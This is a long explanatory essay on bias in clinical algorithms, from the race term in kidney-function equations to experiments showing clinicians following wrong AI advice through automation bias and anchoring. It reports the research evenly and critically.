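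The equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If the difference were a general trait of people with African ancestry, the multiplier should have worked in these populations too.

Supporters of the coefficient argued that it made estimates more accurate for Black Americans on average. If Black patients in the original data had higher filtration at the same creatinine level, a single equation fitted to everyone will tend to give estimates that are too low for them and too high for other patients. Removing race therefore changes which patients the errors affect. An estimate that is too low can lead to an unnecessary diagnosis or too small a dose of a drug, while one that is too high can delay a transplant. Researchers can measure how large each error is, but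 someone still has to judge which is worse.

American kidney specialists eventually discussed that decision openly. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, which compared the options on accuracy and five other criteria, including the consequences for care. According to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended a 2021 equation that researchers had refitted without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, made race-neutral estimates compulsory for new listings in 2022. This didn't help Black patients already on the list, so from January 2023 the OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* required hospitals to find those who had lost waiting time and restore it.

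By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). When the policy began, the transplant rate rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings for Black candidates and did not change significantly for other candidates. The rate for Black candidates then declined slowly.

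Computed results were hard to correct years later. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction, perhaps because some learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed and because some hospitals had fewer resources to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that 104 of 274 eligible patients at one centre lacked the necessary laboratory documents.

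McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. But KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from race-based tools. Leaving race out does not guarantee neutrality. The old equation, which was based on 249 men, has no race term, and clinicians still use it to set drug doses. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for it to be replaced, partly because its developers had studied such a narrow group.

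### Evidence that people hold the belief

In 2019, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues interviewed 20 people, including 12 experts in clinical genetics, about software that suggests a diagnosis of a rare genetic disorder from a photograph of the patient's face (*Democratising or disrupting diagnosis?*, 2023). All 20 described the software's diagnoses as potentially more accurate, scientific or unbiased than clinical judgement alone. One geneticist said that showing a photograph to a colleague was "very, very subjective", whereas the software was "a sort of objective tool". Another interviewee found it "cleaner". A spokesperson for a patient group liked the idea that "the computer does the same job for everybody", treating consistency as a reason to expect fairness.

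Developers train this software on photographs of people already diagnosed, some by a genetic test and some by a doctor's assessment. The "objective tool" has therefore partly learned the subjective judgement it is supposed to replace.

Many of the interviewees worried that the training photographs did not represent all ethnic groups, and one geneticist warned against building another tool "that only helps white people". Another interviewee called bias "a transient problem" that better data could solve. People can evidently know that a tool may be biased and still think of it as objective. We can't tell from these interviews how common this is among geneticists in general, because most of the interviewees belonged to a consortium that researches the technology.

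For *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (2023), Amann, Vayena and colleagues interviewed 34 people in Germany and Switzerland, including 14 health professionals, about AI in stroke care. None mentioned having worked with medical AI or been treated with it, so their answers are expectations. Some hoped it would make care more objective and therefore fairer. One professional wanted decisions to depend less on assumptions about patients who are old or look a certain way. A clinician with a similar hope then began to doubt it, asking whether someone with a genetic risk of stroke should get more care than someone whose smoking contributed to it. People define justice differently, the clinician said, and software could apply either answer consistently.

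Schenk tested the appeal of consistency in an experiment with 793 students at two Swiss universities. They read about an AI that decides, with no human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused a minor injury. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the events were the same, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students read all four combinations and rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was to use the AI.

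Consistency raised the rating by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. The statement about consistency did not cover whether the AI convicted the right people or treated different groups alike, so students valued consistency without any evidence of fairness. But Schenk asked whether the AI was permissible, not whether it was impartial, and students judging an imaginary court may not think like doctors using a risk score. The larger effect of empathy also shows that people want more from a decision-maker than rules alone provide. Schenk cites other research in which people rated algorithms as less fair than humans and judges stopped using algorithms because they didn't trust them.

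The interviews and the experiment make it likely that many people associate computation with impartiality. They don't measure how often the association leads a clinician to accept wrong advice.

### Does fluent prose have the same effect?

LLMs don't fit the ideal of mechanical objectivity well. They produce prose instead of numbers, and their output isn't consistent from one run to the next. If their advice looks impartial to clinicians, the reason may be the general reputation of computers or the even, confident tone of the writing. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

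*Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) comes closest to testing the first. The researchers showed 233 people a short tweet containing a true or false claim, attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the claims as more objective and less biased. Overall, however, attributing the claim to a human or an AI made no significant difference. A difference appeared only among strong believers, in an analysis the researchers had not planned. A tweet is also very different from a page of reasoning about a patient.

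Doctors change their decisions after reading LLM advice, as the chest-pain trial described below shows, but that could be because the advice was sensible. To test whether advice seems more impartial just because it comes from an LLM, researchers would have to give clinicians the same paragraph of advice, attribute it to either a colleague or an LLM, and ask how fair they thought it was. They would also need to vary the writing style, because an LLM's fluency could make advice more persuasive without making it seem more neutral.

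### When the model is less biased than the doctor

A doctor's judgement isn't a neutral standard either, and a model can be less biased. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions, and after each answer they could consult GPT-4 and revise it. For two questions they read a prepared response, and for the other two they could ask the model whatever they liked.

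| | White man | Black woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct before advice** | 47% | 63% | 16 points |
| **Correct after advice** | 65% | 80% | 15 points |

The physicians did better with the Black woman from the start, the reverse of what an earlier study with the same case had found. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias among doctors is not consistent. GPT-4 was more even-handed than the physicians on this case, giving similar advice in repeated tests whether or not the prompt mentioned the patient's race and sex.

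Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. That fits the results, but the advice didn't reduce the gap either. The groups of physicians started with different accuracy and improved by about the same amount, so their decisions remained unequal even though the advice was even-handed. With 25 physicians in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest difference in improvement. Race and sex changed together, so it's unclear from the results which of them caused the gap.

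The trial also includes a question on which GPT-4 recommended emergency care that most physicians had missed. The correct response to this question, the first in the trial, was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of physicians chose this at first, while 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days and 26% would have started a daily low-dose aspirin and seen the patient again in a week. Many of the improvements came on this question. GPT-4's prompt described an abnormality on the heart tracing that physicians had to spot for themselves, although Goh and colleagues doubt that this advantage mattered much. By May 2024, the same prompt sometimes produced a recommendation for a stress test, which was the physicians' most common mistake.

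A simple rule can help when doctors apply a guideline unevenly. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Black women had lower odds of taking one (odds ratio 0.53). Software that applied the eligibility criteria to every record would have flagged all 808 women. Whether those not taking a statin then got one would still depend on their doctors and on why they weren't taking it. The review calls AI's role in reducing physicians' bias uncertain.

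### When the appearance is deserved

A computed result is as impartial as it looks only if the label matches what matters to the patient, the inputs are equally accurate for different groups, and the errors do not fall much more heavily on one group than on another. The people responsible should also be able to state and defend the threshold they chose.

Rerunning the software can confirm that it is consistent, but checking whether it is fair requires outside information. For the kidney formula, that means measuring filtration directly in patients from each group and comparing the results with the estimates. For an oximeter, it means testing blood samples. Swapping the patient's race or sex in an LLM prompt can reveal that the model treats otherwise identical descriptions differently, but it won't reveal that a doctor left a symptom out of one patient's notes.

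Even when measurements are good, someone may still have to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose a disease is more common in group A than in group B, and a score sorts patients into high and low risk. In both groups, 60% of patients with a high score are ill and 10% of those with a low score are ill.

| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | 50 patients, 30 ill | 20 patients, 12 ill |
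| **Low score** | 50 patients, 5 ill | 80 patients, 8 ill |
| **Ill patients missed** | 5 of 35 (14%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| **Healthy patients flagged** | 20 of 65 (31%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, so a doctor who reads it correctly will not be misled about either. But an ill patient in group B is almost three times as likely to be missed, and a healthy patient in group A is three times as likely to have unnecessary tests. Whenever a disease is more common in one group, an imperfect score cannot mean the same thing in both groups and also miss ill patients and flag healthy ones at the same rates in both. A hospital has to decide which kind of equality matters more for the disease in question, and it cannot settle this by collecting more data.

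## How a clinician comes to accept a wrong recommendation

A pathologist looks at a magnified image of a tumour and estimates what percentage of its cells are cancerous. At 25% or more, the laboratory can sequence the tumour's DNA directly to look for mutations that affect treatment. Suppose she would have correctly estimated 20% on her own, but an AI estimate of 40% is already on the screen. She settles on 26%, glances at the image again, sees plenty of cancer cells, and signs the report without counting any. The sample goes for sequencing with too little tumour DNA, so the test may miss a mutation and her patient may get the wrong treatment.

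Psychologists have an explanation for each of these steps, but they have tested some of the explanations far more thoroughly than others.

### The pull of the suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 after finding that even an irrelevant number could have this effect. A colleague's estimate might therefore influence the pathologist's just as the AI's does. Anchoring can thus produce errors that look like automation bias in someone who does not especially trust machines.

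Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, so the researchers did not choose its errors. Its estimates were very accurate on about half the images and often far from the correct percentage on the rest.

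The researchers counted an automation bias error when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% line, but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%. In another 29, an AI estimate on the correct side brought the expert over from the wrong side. The experts therefore lost more correct classifications than they gained in these 67 changes, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. Without the countdown, for instance, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

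The 7% is too low for most purposes, because the 560 estimates include every one where the AI was right or the expert started out wrong, and this kind of error was impossible in those cases. In the eardrum study, participants abandoned 54% of their correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong, but those were only about 3% of all assisted diagnoses. On the other hand, neither Rosbach and colleagues' study nor the eardrum study had a group that judged twice without advice. Pathologists often disagree with one another on this task, so some of the 38 estimates would probably have become wrong even without the AI's advice.

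To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues treated the final estimate as a weighted average. If *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the final one, then

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*,

where *w* is the weight the expert gives to the advice. An expert who ignores the AI has a weight of 0, and one who copies it has a weight of 1. In a regression that estimated the two weights separately, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55.

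A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable. If the expert and the AI are about equally accurate and err independently, she should average the two estimates. But she should give much less weight to bad advice, and the experts only partly managed this. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own had been, and 0.30 when it was further away. At a weight of 0.30, someone who would have said 20% and sees an AI estimate of 40% says 26%, like the pathologist above.

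Some of this pull may be an artefact of the regression. An expert who ignored the AI and looked again would tend to come closer to the truth if her first estimate was far off. An accurate AI is also close to the truth, so some of her improvement would appear in the regression as the AI's influence. The weight of 0.30 on bad advice is harder to explain this way, because in those cases the AI was further from the truth than she was.

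The study reports automation bias and anchoring separately, but the two figures partly describe the same behaviour. An expert who moves from 60% to 52% after seeing the AI's estimate is as anchored as one who moves from 20% to 28%, but only the second crosses the 25% threshold and can count towards the 7% automation bias figure. Neither figure isolates the effect of the estimate coming from a computer. To measure that, researchers would have to show other experts the same estimates and attribute them to a colleague. Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually move about 30% of the way towards advice, less than these experts moved, but that average comes from other tasks and other kinds of people.

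### Looking for support

Once the pathologist has 26% in mind, she may notice the crowded parts of the image more than the sparse ones. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the habit of giving too much weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. She may also stop looking, which is how *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation bias. Either habit would leave her with the wrong answer, and it's hard to tell from her decisions alone which one led her there.

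*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports a prescribing experiment that recorded part of participants' search for information. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. For each invented patient, they had a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe on a simulated system, and one of the drugs was dangerous for that patient. They could open a drug reference in the system at any time. The researchers told them that the decision aid could be wrong, showed them how to check it, and instructed them to trust the reference if the two disagreed.

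Some scenarios had no aid. In others, a correct aid flagged the dangerous drug. In the rest, a wrong aid failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one instead, so students could make an omission error, a commission error or both.

Students obeyed the false alarm in 65% of the scenarios where it appeared. Not checking was a large part of the reason, since those who never opened the reference for that drug obeyed 83% of the time. But students who opened it, and so could see the information that contradicted the alarm, still obeyed 46% of the time.

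The students may have read the page selectively, picking out whatever made the alarm seem reasonable, or they may have skimmed it. When the aid was wrong, students who obeyed the alarm spent about 24% of their time on drug references, compared with 30% for those who made no such error, which fits skimming slightly better. The system logged which pages students opened and for how long, but not which lines they read or how they interpreted them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can look at the right information and still go wrong, but it is a reasonable guess, not a finding, that they look for support for the machine's advice.

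### Whether to check at all

Results for the dangerous drug show more clearly how an aid changes checking.

| | No aid | Correct aid | Wrong aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opened the reference for the dangerous drug** | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| **Prescribed the dangerous drug** | 47% | 8% | 77% |

The drop from 47% to 15% doesn't look like laziness, because students with a correct aid checked this drug almost as often as students with no aid. Students also opened the reference for the harmless drug in 49% of the scenarios where it set off a false alarm. Students with an aid looked up a drug about half the time if there was an alert about it, true or false, and rarely if there wasn't, so the aid affected which drugs they checked more than whether they checked at all.

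Reduced checking accounts for only part of the extra errors. If the wrong aid had only made students open the reference less often, without changing the error rates among those who did or didn't open it, they would have prescribed the dangerous drug in about 54% of scenarios. The actual figure was 77%. Most of the remaining gap comes from students who never opened the reference. Without an aid, 43% of them avoided the drug anyway, presumably because they knew or suspected something about it, compared with only 17% with the wrong aid. This calculation is rough, because students who look things up may differ from those who don't, but it suggests that the lack of a warning about the drug also discouraged students from using what they already knew. The false alarm may have added to the effect by making students feel they were done once they had found a problem.

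Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the name "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as reassurance that a patient is safe. They present it as a hypothesis to be tested, and the claim that it grows as clinicians trust a system more is still conjecture. The basic behaviour is better supported, because the prescribing students checked a drug much less when a working aid gave no alert about it than when they had no aid.

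### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) use a review of experiments to develop a joint model of complacency and automation bias centred on attention. Someone with several tasks may take attention away from the one a machine seems to be handling. In their review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, although earlier researchers had regarded it mainly as a bias in decision-making.

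The attention account would explain how a student can open the right page and miss what is on it, since she may have looked at the page without paying much attention. Lyell and colleagues found some support for this in a separate analysis of the same students. Those who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load (they put less mental effort into the task) than those who didn't. The analysis found no such difference for commission errors, so the attention account explains why students miss problems better than it explains why they follow false alarms.

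Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. This account is so broad that few results could contradict it. They offer it as a framework for further research, which is its best use. It includes the finding that both experts and novices are susceptible. They also claim that training cannot prevent automation bias.

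In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested whether it is worse for an aid to disappear or to be wrong. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Two groups had an aid that gave correct diagnoses for several trials, long enough for people to depend on it. When it first failed, it disappeared for one group and gave the other a wrong diagnosis. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

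Both failures made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did. Wickens and colleagues interpret the delays and somewhat higher error rate after the aid vanished as complacency. Losing the aid probably did less damage because people notice when an expected diagnosis is missing and start working on the problem themselves, whereas a wrong diagnosis looks exactly like the earlier correct ones.

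This simulation was outside medicine and covered only the first failure, after which people may become warier. If the result carries over, a hospital that rehearses for software outages is preparing for the less dangerous kind of failure. Drug alerts are a harder case. Unlike with the vanished diagnosis, the prescriber can't see that an alert is missing, because most safe prescriptions produce no alert either.

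### Advice that takes work to check, and too little time

Verification complexity is roughly how much information a person has to find and combine to tell whether advice is right. To check an alert about a penicillin allergy, a doctor may need one line of the patient's record. To check a suggested dose, she may need the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, and the rule that connects them.

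Lyell and Coiera rated the tasks in 40 experiments this way, only six of them from health care. They found the bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, and concluded that it depends on the mental load of the decision, whether that load comes from several tasks or one difficult one.

The prescribing experiment only partly fits this explanation. Students with eight drugs to prescribe spent a smaller share of their time on references than students with three (about 20% compared with 34%), as one would expect if the extra work discouraged checking. Yet they were no more prone to automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that interruptions made no difference either. Lyell and colleagues suggest that prescribing even three drugs may have been complex enough to produce the full effect. That would reconcile the two results,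 but confirming it would require an experiment with an easier task. The evidence linking verification complexity to automation bias still comes mostly from comparisons between studies that also differed in many other ways.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed, although being rushed ought to matter for the same reason, since it leaves a clinician less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation under time pressure and another in which they depended on it less. In a third study, where people used an AI to predict students' performance, those with less time were less able to move away from its suggestion. A study of shoppers' price judgements, however, found that time pressure had no effect on anchoring.

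The pathology experiment also had mixed results on time pressure. With a ten-second countdown, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but they made the same number of automation bias errors with the countdown as without it, 19 in 280. The errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that haste makes the bias more severe. But with only 19 errors in each group, varying widely in size, the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure of a pathologist's work, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

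One possible explanation for these results is that people in a hurry do whatever is quickest. Reading the AI's number takes a second, while counting the cells takes minutes, so a hurried pathologist relies on the number. If consulting the aid is slow, a hurried clinician may skip it. This explanation is speculative, and time pressure isn't necessary for automation bias, since the prescribing students showed it with no time limit.

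### The signature

The pathologist who signs the report is responsible for it, but she may feel that the AI has taken on part of the job. PSQH describes people mentally handing both a task and the responsibility for it to an automated system, and becoming less vigilant as a result. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests only that clinicians who stop looking for evidence are "perhaps transferring responsibility". It adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal.

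This is the least tested of the four steps. A clinician who stops checking because she feels less responsible makes the same errors as one who stops because the aid is usually right, so researchers can't tell the two causes apart from the errors in these experiments. A fair test would keep the aid the same, vary how accountable clinicians are for mistakes, and record whether they check more. Asking a second person to check is not a dependable remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, though that could be because everyone on the team sees the same advice.

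A signature also doesn't show whether the clinician counted carefully or only glanced. Karraz and Shahin argue that when software misses something and the clinician then misses it too, the incident record will contain only the clinician's error. If they are right, hospitals will underestimate how often software contributes to missed diagnoses by failing to flag something.

### When a check is worth making

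Nobody can verify everything, and a clinician who tried would lose most of the benefit of having an aid. A simple rule is to check when

*e* × *C* × *d* > *k*,

where *e* is the probability that the advice is wrong, *C* is the cost of an error that gets through, *d* is the chance that a check would catch it, and *k* is the cost of the check, in the same unit as *C*. The left side is the harm that an average check prevents.

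Suppose an error does 10 units of harm, a check catches 60% of errors, and the effort of checking is equivalent to 0.4 units of harm. The 60% may be close to realistic, since the prescribing students who opened the right reference avoided the error a little over half the time. If the aid is wrong for 2% of patients, a check prevents an average of 0.02 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.12 units of harm, which is less than the effort it takes. If the aid is wrong for 20% of patients, a check prevents 1.2 units, three times the effort. Checking becomes worthwhile when the error rate exceeds 0.4/6, or about 7%.

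An aid can have a low error rate overall and a high one for a particular group of patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients belong to a group that the aid handles badly. If it is wrong for 10 of those 50 (20%) and 10 of the other 950 (about 1%), its overall error rate is 2%.

| Whom she checks | Cost of checks | Errors that get through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| **Everybody** | 400 | 8 | 480 |
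| **Only the 50** | 20 | 14 | 160 |

A clinician who knows only the aid's average reliability will compare the first two rows and sensibly decide to check nobody. This leaves unchecked a group that makes up a twentieth of her patients but accounts for half of the aid's errors. She has become complacent about those patients, though she may be neither careless nor lazy and may even be right about how reliable the aid is overall.

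The rule gives another reason to worry about verification complexity, which raises *k* and lowers *d*. If *k* is 0.8 and a check catches only 30% of errors, checking isn't worthwhile until the aid is wrong for 27% of patients. Even the 50, for whom it is wrong 20% of the time, are then not worth checking. That would be a reason to decide their cases without the aid, since it would make little sense to accept unchecked advice that is wrong so often.

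She is unlikely to discover the 50 herself, because she sees too few of them. If she checks her first 50 patients, regardless of group, she has a 55% chance of catching no errors. She may well conclude that the aid is reliable and stop checking, so she will catch no later errors that could change her mind.

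## How much accuracy clinicians lose when the advice is wrong

When the aid was wrong, the Australian medical students prescribed the dangerous drug 30 percentage points more often than with no aid. For other trainees and qualified clinicians, estimates of the loss in accuracy range from almost nothing to nearly 70 percentage points. Some of that variation reflects who took part, but much of it depends on what the researchers compared.

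Some of the first measurements came from computer-aided mammography, in which software marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported that when the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it were more likely to miss the cancer than people reading without it. The 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled the few clinical studies that could be combined and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. The aids in those studies were much simpler than today's models, so the figure is mainly useful for comparison.

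### Mammograms with planted errors

Some of the largest losses in accuracy come from a 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The 27 radiologists rated the mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews the results, which differed with the radiologists' experience.

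| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Faced with the 12 wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist gave the correct rating 2.4 times on average, and a very experienced one 5.5 times.

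As in the eardrum study, the gap between accuracy with right and wrong advice overstates the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and this study had no unaided readings to correct for that. The inexperienced radiologists probably lost well under 60 percentage points. Still, a small loss would be surprising, since people who reach 80% with good suggestions are unlikely to manage only 20% by themselves.

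A wrong rating doesn't always harm the patient. A woman whose mammogram belongs in category 5 will usually have a biopsy even if the radiologist rates it category 4.

### A model with a built-in bias

An experiment published the same year did include unaided decisions. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The clinicians reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

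The clinicians diagnosed two patients alone, with an accuracy of 73.0%. For six others, they saw a model's predictions. Three sets of predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and three came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

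Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap explanation, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows the change from unaided accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | No explanation | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

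The biased predictions, when shown without explanations, raised the clinicians' error rate from 27% to about 38%. This relative increase of roughly 42% is somewhat larger than the 26% in the older studies.

The loss is much smaller than the gaps in the mammogram experiment, partly because it is measured against unaided accuracy. The clinicians also had a history and laboratory results to check the prediction against. They judged three diagnoses for each patient, so a model that misled them about pneumonia may not have affected their other two answers.

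The heatmaps were supposed to expose the bias. For patients aged 80 or older, for example, they could highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Accuracy with the biased models was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be nothing or a modest benefit. To use the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, realise that the model was responding to age, and then discount the prediction. Jabbour said that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), found mixed results for other kinds of explanation.

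### The break-even point

Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias a hospital can tolerate before it would be better off without the aid. Let *b* be the share of the aid's outputs that are of the biased kind, and suppose the rest are like the standard model's. Without explanations, the average change in clinicians' accuracy, in percentage points, is

2.9(1 − *b*) − 11.3*b* = 2.9 − 14.2*b*.

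The net effect on accuracy is zero when the share of biased outputs, *b*, is 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. Above that share, clinicians do worse with the aid than alone, because a biased output lowers accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raises it.

The 20% is the share of patients who get biased outputs, not the share who get wrong ones, because the standard model also made mistakes and the gain of 2.9 points already includes their effect. The calculation assumes that patients who get biased outputs are about as hard to diagnose as the others, and that every correct diagnosis is worth the same.

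The break-even calculation also assumes that each biased output does the same damage however common such outputs are, which is doubtful. Half of the predictions in the experiment were biased, which gave clinicians some chance to become suspicious. If only one in twenty were biased, clinicians might trust the aid more and lose more than 11.3 points of accuracy each time it misled them, which would lower the break-even point.

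The estimate is imprecise even if all the assumptions hold. The break-even point is 3% with the smallest plausible gain and the largest plausible loss, and 42% with the largest plausible gain and the smallest plausible loss. With heatmaps, it is 4.4/(4.4 + 9.1), or about 33%, but most of the same uncertainty applies.

An aid can raise average accuracy and still badly harm one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients are 80 or older and the model is biased only for them. Average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points, so the hospital would appear to benefit, but accuracy for these patients would fall by 11.3 points.

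### Newer experiments

Since 2025 researchers have tested other tasks and professions. Apart from the eardrum study, these experiments are mostly small.

In a 2026 preprint, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues gave each of 21 clinicians the records of four real children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. About half of the clinicians were still in training. For two of the four records, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

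Only ten of the aided decisions involved a wrong suggestion. Trainees made four of these and got all of them wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of their six right. This difference could be due to chance. If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still come from the trained clinicians about 7% of the time.

In one of the study's records, the researchers had mistakenly left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. Six clinicians read this record while the software suggested that the child did not have autism, and four of them decided wrongly. Without the software, three of six did. The numbers are far too small to show an effect of the software, but clinicians clearly don't always use the answer even when it is in the record.

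*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant saw 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by an LLM, and the advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. The 16% includes some decisions that participants failed to record within a time limit. Without them, the figure is 13%.

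Participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, so they had ample warning that the aid was unreliable. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than their trust in right ones. They evidently sensed some of the difference, yet they still accepted half of the wrong advice. The study cannot show how much the advice reduced their accuracy, because they never made a diagnosis of their own. Participants were recruited through a paid online panel that did not check their licences.

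A similar mismatch appears in breast imaging. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Turkish radiology residents written reports of 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a misleading estimate. Each resident saw only one version, so the cases were equally difficult with both kinds of advice.

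Residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 84% of cases with sensible estimates and 67% of cases with misleading ones. Even when they interpreted the findings correctly and placed the case in the right BI-RADS group, they followed a misleading estimate on the next step 19% of the time.

### Who is most easily misled

In the breast study, residents in their first three years accounted for almost all of the lost accuracy. The table compares their results with those of other studies that grouped clinicians by experience or training. For studies with more than two groups, the table shows only the least and most experienced.

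| Study and measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| **Dratsch and colleagues:** correct, right → wrong advice | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| **Dusunceli Atman and colleagues:** correct next step, right → wrong advice | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| **Leroy and colleagues:** correct, right → wrong advice | 69% → 0% | 56% → 67% |
| **Hedman and colleagues:** correct, no advice → wrong advice | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |

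In every row, the more experienced group did better with wrong advice. This may be because experienced clinicians are harder to sway, or because they are just as easy to sway but know more to begin with.

Only the eardrum study, in the last row, has the unaided figures needed to tell these apart, and the result depends on the measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points among the medical students and 20 among the most experienced physicians, so experience gave no protection in absolute terms. But the students lost about half of the answers they would have got right alone, while the experienced physicians lost just over a third. Experience made the physicians somewhat less likely to be swayed by wrong advice, but they also had more correct answers to lose.

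*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a sharper difference between inexperienced and very experienced readers. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. Of the scans that the AI falsely marked, the inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the mark. The very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's marks could have changed the result considerably.

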